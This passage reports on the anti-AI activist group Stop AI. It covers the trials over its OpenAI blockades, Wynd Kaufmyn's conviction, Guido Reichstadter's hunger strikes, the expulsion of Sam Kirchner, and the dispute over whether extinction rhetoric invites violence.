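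### The Altman subpoena and the necessity defence

Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn faced misdemeanour charges, including trespassing, over the OpenAI protests. They readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business. They wanted a trial because it would give them a public hearing, and Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury of "normal people" considered whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

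The group's most widely reported moment came in November 2025, when a member of the defence team walked up to Altman on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served him with a subpoena to testify at the trial. Reichstadter said the blockades were the reason Altman had been called "to testify to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". He was right that without the arrests there would have been no trial, and so no subpoena.

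Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had not come to court. The trial moved to 5 December and then to 29 January 2026. A court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, although Kaufmyn still hoped her lawyer could issue it again.

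Altman's testimony would have mattered mainly for the necessity defence, which excuses an otherwise criminal act done to prevent a greater harm. His past remark that the worst case from AI would be "lights out for all of us" could have helped to show that the defendants' fear was reasonable.

To use the necessity defence in California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided. They must also show that they believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person in their position would have believed it too. A judge can refuse to put the defence to the jury if there is too little evidence for any one of these points.

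Kaufmyn could have made a good case that she sincerely believed in the danger. She would have had more trouble showing that chaining the door was necessary to prevent it, since the office was closed and OpenAI could resume work on Monday. Prosecutors could also have pointed to legal alternatives, such as demonstrating on the pavement or lobbying Congress. A defendant might answer that those methods had failed and time was running out, but would then have to explain why a short blockade was any more likely to succeed.

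Climate activists have used the defence with mixed results, and judges sometimes prevent such arguments from reaching a jury. Just Stop Oil reported, for example, that a judge ruled out the defences of proportionality and belief in consent before the trial of two of its supporters who had sprayed paint on an Oxford library. An acquittal would also have given Stop AI less than it hoped for, because one jury's verdict does not bind other courts and prosecutors could still have charged the next person who blocked a door.

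### Kaufmyn's conviction

Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city. About 20 members came to a press conference before her first court appearance. Of the news outlets that received the group's press release, only Gazetteer SF attended. Kaufmyn said many people were probably watching the livestream. She also said the court had summoned her only the previous Thursday, which left little time to publicise the trial.

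The jury found her guilty of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on 9 June 2026 in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026).

Neither Jenkins's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* makes clear whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury consider the necessity defence. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, had planned to argue it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, which suggests that the court heard at least some evidence about the dangers of AI. Stop AI had wanted the jury to decide on the defence, but the jury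 either rejected it or never got to consider it.

Jenkins, the San Francisco District Attorney, said that the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". The protest sounds fairly harmless in her office's account, in which the police offered to let it continue a few feet away, but a chained door could endanger anyone inside during a fire. Her office also did not need to prove that AI is safe to show that the protesters had trespassed. Kaufmyn was surprised by the verdict after Russell's testimony and said, "It really made me disappointed in humans."

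Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns, according to Mishaan. The conviction for trespassing with intent to interfere remained. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but with credit for time served she had only seven left to serve. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

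Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. Her sentence, due to begin on 14 August, drew some of the attention that the opening of the trial had not. *Democracy Now!*, in "AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity", described her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. Reichstadter had already spent time in jail while awaiting trial, so the description can be true only of sentences after a conviction.

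By then Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall, because they thought legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the city's supervisors, starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from City College. A city cannot impose a worldwide ban, but lobbying its supervisors is legal and may be a better way to find allies than blocking a door. Reichstadter had not given up on blockades, and was arrested at Anthropic that November.

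### The charges against Reichstadter

It is unclear whether Reichstadter's own case over the OpenAI blockades has ended, or how. He was Kaufmyn's co-defendant when the court set the trial for 29 January 2026, but she later stood trial without him, and he spoke at her press conference outside City Hall. Gazetteer SF described her as the first member to stand trial, which implies that no San Francisco jury had convicted or acquitted him by then. Prosecutors may have dropped his charges, resolved them without a trial or left them pending. The result of his December 2025 arrest for allegedly violating the stay-away order is also unclear. He received another court date over the blockade of Anthropic.

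## Recruitment, Reichstadter's role as spokesman and the end of the partnership

Stop AI needs new members to replace those who go to jail, and far more to get near 12 million. It has looked for them mostly by cheap means, holding meetings open to newcomers, running a public online forum and listing its protests on Luma, an event sign-up website. Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt, found five protests outside OpenAI listed there for 2025, on 10 January, 18 April, 23 May, 25 July and 24 October. All were on Fridays, at irregular intervals of five to fourteen weeks. The page also listed a March protest against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

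Stop AI also sent press releases, but gave reporters little time to act on them. Its 24 July release announced a protest for the next afternoon, under a headline that included the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" Kirchner was more successful on podcasts. In October 2024 he told *For Humanity*, a podcast about extinction risk from AI, that he wanted to "get on the news". Its host, John Sherman, then made a documentary with the group. The film had about 60,000 views before it disappeared from YouTube.

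The founders also recruited at protests about other causes. They met Wynd Kaufmyn at a demonstration in support of Palestine outside an air force base and told her about Stop AI. Morgan names the base as Andrews, in Maryland, but an account in The Atlantic of a similar protest suggests Travis, between San Francisco and Sacramento. Travis seems much more likely because all three lived in the Bay Area. Kaufmyn started going to meetings, sat down in front of OpenAI's doors in February 2025, and was on the group's leadership council a year later.

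Kaufmyn joined Stop AI more for political reasons than out of fear of extinction. She had moved to the Bay Area as a graduate student, attracted by its radical politics, and she told Morgan that the AI problem exists because "we have corporations running the world". For her the campaign is "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist". A protest about Palestine was a good place to find someone like her, who already knew how to organise and accepted that protesters might have to break the law. But recruits like her had their own reasons for opposing AI companies, and the group later had to decide how much of its message to give to them.

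### Turnout

In early 2025 Stop AI had four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a report in The Register that Weiss-Blatt quotes. In 2026 about 20 people came to its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and about 20 to another after her sentencing. Attendance isn't the same as membership, but the group seems to have hardly grown in more than a year. If it had doubled every two months, the rate needed to reach 3.5% of Americans within three years, it would have had over 1,000 members after the first year.

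Gazetteer SF wrote in 2026 that Stop AI had "struggled to gain traction" in San Francisco. It called the group's online presence meagre and its organisers hard to reach. It repeated the judgement after the sentencing, noting that the group was struggling despite a growing public outcry over data centres and the risks of AI.

Other protests against AI companies drew far more people. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds marched in July from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people in San Francisco were therefore willing to protest against AI, but few of them joined Stop AI. Someone who dislikes a data centre or fears for their job may not want a permanent ban on AGI, and may be even less willing to be arrested.

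### The quarrel with AI safety organisations

The most obvious recruits were people who already believed that AGI could kill everyone. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the research on AI safety. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, one of the movement's main conferences, while Neil Buddy Shah was speaking. Shah chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. The protester called him a murderer and, in coarser words, called the audience cowards. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who himself warns about the technology.

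Stop AI behaved similarly online. It criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. It also called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer". Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where the group had announced its October 2024 sit-in and where Reichstadter later published the statement about his hunger strike.

Transformer described the group's approach to the rest of the AI safety world as "extremely adversarial". It is hard to say how much support Stop AI lost through the conference protest itself, because PauseAI US had refused to work with it from the beginning. The anger had some logic, because if Anthropic is endangering everyone, a respected charity executive who helps oversee it makes it look more responsible than it is. But some people in the audience might have agreed with that criticism, and insulting them was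 a poor way to seek their support.

Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism who has called the movement "sort of a cult", was one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters and appeared on the first episode of its podcast. Some AI researchers also remained willing to help. Valerie Sizemore, the group's press coordinator, called David Krueger's nonprofit Evitable loosely affiliated with Stop AI, and Stuart Russell testified at Kaufmyn's trial.

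### What Reichstadter says in public

Reichstadter became the group's best-known voice, partly because he was so often the one arrested. He argues that the leaders of AI companies are knowingly endangering everyone, because they have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe and they continue to build it. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quoted his conclusion that such a company is "not a legitimate business". He also concludes that people have a right to protect themselves and those they love through nonviolent direct action.

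The first step has good support, since Altman and others have said such things. But Reichstadter has sometimes gone beyond it. When he promoted the October 2024 blockade, he wrote about OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." Knowingly risking people's deaths is a different fault from wanting them dead. Someone who drives too fast knows that he might kill a pedestrian, and we blame him for it, but he doesn't want to. Company leaders may also believe, perhaps very wrongly, that AI will arrive anyway and that the world is safer if they build it first.

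Reichstadter appeals to self-defence, but most people think a person may use force against an attacker if nothing else will work, so he needs a further reason why resistance to AI companies must stay nonviolent. In a 2022 video from the Washington bridge, he gave the reason that "civil resistance works", which makes the case for nonviolence depend at least in part on its results. In September 2024 he wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He did not ask anyone to do it, and the charges against him concern peaceful blockades. Still, the sentence implies that killing developers would be a proportionate response, which is a strange thing for the co-founder of a nonviolent group to publish.

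He also speaks constantly about time. In December 2025, the day before his arrest at OpenAI, he wrote that every day was a chance to "draw the line which says this far and no farther", and that nobody knew which chance would be the last. This may be why he worries less than others about popularity. "This is not necessarily about reaching everybody," he told Morgan. He wants "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back". That fits the 3.5% target, which leaves out most of the population. But the coalition would still have to be enormous, and far fewer people are willing to go to jail than to march.

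### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter set up a folding chair near the entrance of Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, with a chalkboard that read "Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. In his opening statement he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to immediately stop what they were doing and help repair the harm already done. He also wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence, and call for an end to its development.

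Amodei did not respond. The fast got considerable press coverage for a one-person protest, including in Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism. Wilkins covered its first days for Futurism in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*. Within days, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own fast outside Google DeepMind in London. Three people fasted outside AI companies that month.

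Reichstadter asked Amodei to call for an end to AGI development, which a chief executive can do publicly without first stopping his own company's work. He also demanded that Anthropic itself stop, and it is fair to object that this was asking the impossible, because its competitors would have continued without it. Trazzi's protest, however, put the same pressure on one of those competitors.

It is less clear why a fast would move a company. A prisoner on hunger strike can put great pressure on the government holding him, because the public will blame it if he dies. Anthropic was not holding Reichstadter and could wait. He ended the fast when, as he later put it, his "body was beginning to shut down". Stopping was sensible, as nothing suggested that the company would give way if he continued. In his closing statement he turned from Anthropic to governments, which he accused of protecting "this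 malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race".

In September 2026 he fasted again, at San Francisco City Hall, where Stop AI had also begun to demonstrate. City Hall made more sense as a location because lawmakers can at least bind companies that don't want to stop, although a city has little power over AI research. The fast did not produce a ban, and two months later he was blocking Anthropic's doors. Other activists have continued to hold hunger strikes. Pho reported that on 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of one outside Anthropic.

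### Hall's election and Kirchner's expulsion

According to Morgan, Reichstadter had already left Stop AI when he began his first fast against Anthropic. On 28 October 2025 the remaining members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and had joined earlier that year. The group's banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All", and Hall wanted to change how it talked. He told The Daily Californian that he felt "a moral obligation to warn people", but that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

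Kaufmyn supported the change. She wanted the group to be honest about extinction without making the message "all doom", and to talk more about autonomous weapons, surveillance, job losses and the resources AI uses. With this broader message, Stop AI could address the much larger number of people who dislike AI for such reasons. The change also moved the group away from the founders' strategy, which relied on fear of extinction to make people act quickly.

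Kirchner disagreed. At a planning meeting on 16 November, he argued with the others about the wording for a demonstration and walked out. Hall says that Kirchner came back later that day to ask for access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, hit him several times in the head. Hall also says that Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me" and later apologised. Kaufmyn was not there during the alleged assault. Kirchner has not given a public account.

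Stop AI expelled Kirchner. In a statement that Techdirt reproduced, the group said he had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly. It said members were still in touch with him on the evening of 20 November. The next morning he did not appear in court. Members found his home unlocked and empty, and warned the police and the major AI companies that he might be a danger to himself or others. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and advised staff to take off their badges when leaving the building and not to wear its logo.

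The reports differ on how definite the threat was. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and that Hall had feared Kirchner might get a weapon. Transformer summarized this as an attempt to buy weapons, which Hall had stopped. Goldman reported that callers told police that day that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". The callers' claim is the most serious of these allegations, but it is second-hand, and no attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

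The group spent the following months trying to rebuild. Members of Extinction Rebellion advised it on how activists can look after one another. Its last public event of 2025 was a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies.

### The dispute over extinction rhetoric and violence

Weiss-Blatt thinks nobody should have been surprised. If extinction is imminent, she argues, almost any sacrifice seems small by comparison, and a vulnerable person can come to accept violence without anyone calling for it. In October 2024 Kirchner said on *For Humanity* that his criminal record didn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". That December Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether the movement was creating "the next Unabomber", after the American who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology.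 She deserves some credit for raising the worry almost a year before Kirchner disappeared. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, she made the same argument to Goldman, this time including Pause AI and Yudkowsky.

Remmelt Ellen, by then an adviser to Stop AI, made a narrower criticism. He asked people to act with care, to help find Kirchner and to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. Ellen thinks that AGI would almost certainly cause extinction in the long run, so his objection must have been to the deadline rather than to talk of extinction. A deadline also gives people more reason to give up on peaceful methods, because it leaves less time to try them.

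Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against equating groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He said that the first kind are not responsible for violence just because they exist, and that ignoring people's concerns can itself breed resentment. Sizemore, by then one of five co-leaders of Stop AI, argued that the group's work mattered even more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

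The man accused of attacking Altman's home had once joined Stop AI's online forum, where, according to the group, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. If the charges are true, the rule did not dissuade him from violence itself. He had more contact with Pause AI, a group with much stricter discipline, and posted 34 messages on its server over two years. Pause AI says that none of them explicitly called for violence. His case is therefore weak evidence that Stop AI's harsh tone in particular leads to violence. It fits Weiss-Blatt's broader criticism somewhat better, because both groups teach that AI could soon kill everyone, but two men are too few to show that this belief makes violence more likely.

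Stop AI can be judged more fairly on how it responded when it became worried about one of its founders. It reported him to the police and to the companies it was campaigning against, and made the matter public. City Journal, which shares much of Weiss-Blatt's concern about radicalisation, credited the group for this.

The two sides also disagree about whether the danger is real. Weiss-Blatt considers talk of extinction misleading, so in her view activists would lose nothing by giving it up. Someone who believes the warnings can't drop them just because a listener might react badly, any more than a doctor can hide a dangerous diagnosis. But a doctor can choose the words and avoid naming a date that nobody knows. Hall tried to do this with a softer message. Calling AI developers murderers or writing about bullets adds nothing to the warning and makes violence easier to excuse.

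### Reichstadter's departure and return

Stop AI's press release of 24 July 2025 still listed Reichstadter as a co-founder and press contact. Morgan wrote that he left in August amid internal disputes. Stop AI gave a different version in a post on 14 April 2026, which Goldman paraphrased as saying that both founders "were removed" from the group in 2025. The two versions may describe the same event, since a person can leave under pressure and call it his own decision. Both sides had an interest in how the departure was described. Morgan had interviewed Reichstadter at length, and Stop AI was writing four days after the attack on Altman's home, when it wanted to show its current leaders' commitment to nonviolence.

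The break was not complete. A release for a November 2025 press conference still listed Reichstadter with Kaufmyn and Kirchner as Stop AI defendants. In February 2026 Morgan described him as acting independently and recruiting people for the cause. A few months later he stood beside Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall at a press conference about a trial in which he had been a co-defendant, which gave him his own reasons to attend. Gazetteer SF called him "arguably the most radical and well-known activist currently affiliated with Stop AI" but did not say that he had formally rejoined.

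The blockades of 2024 and February 2025 were Stop AI actions, and Reichstadter took part as one of the group's leaders. If Morgan's date is right, he was acting independently of the group when he fasted outside Anthropic and when he returned to OpenAI in December 2025 against a judge's order, although news reports often connected both with Stop AI. It is less clear whether the November 2026 blockade of Anthropic was his own action or the group's, because Stop AI's demonstrators were there too.
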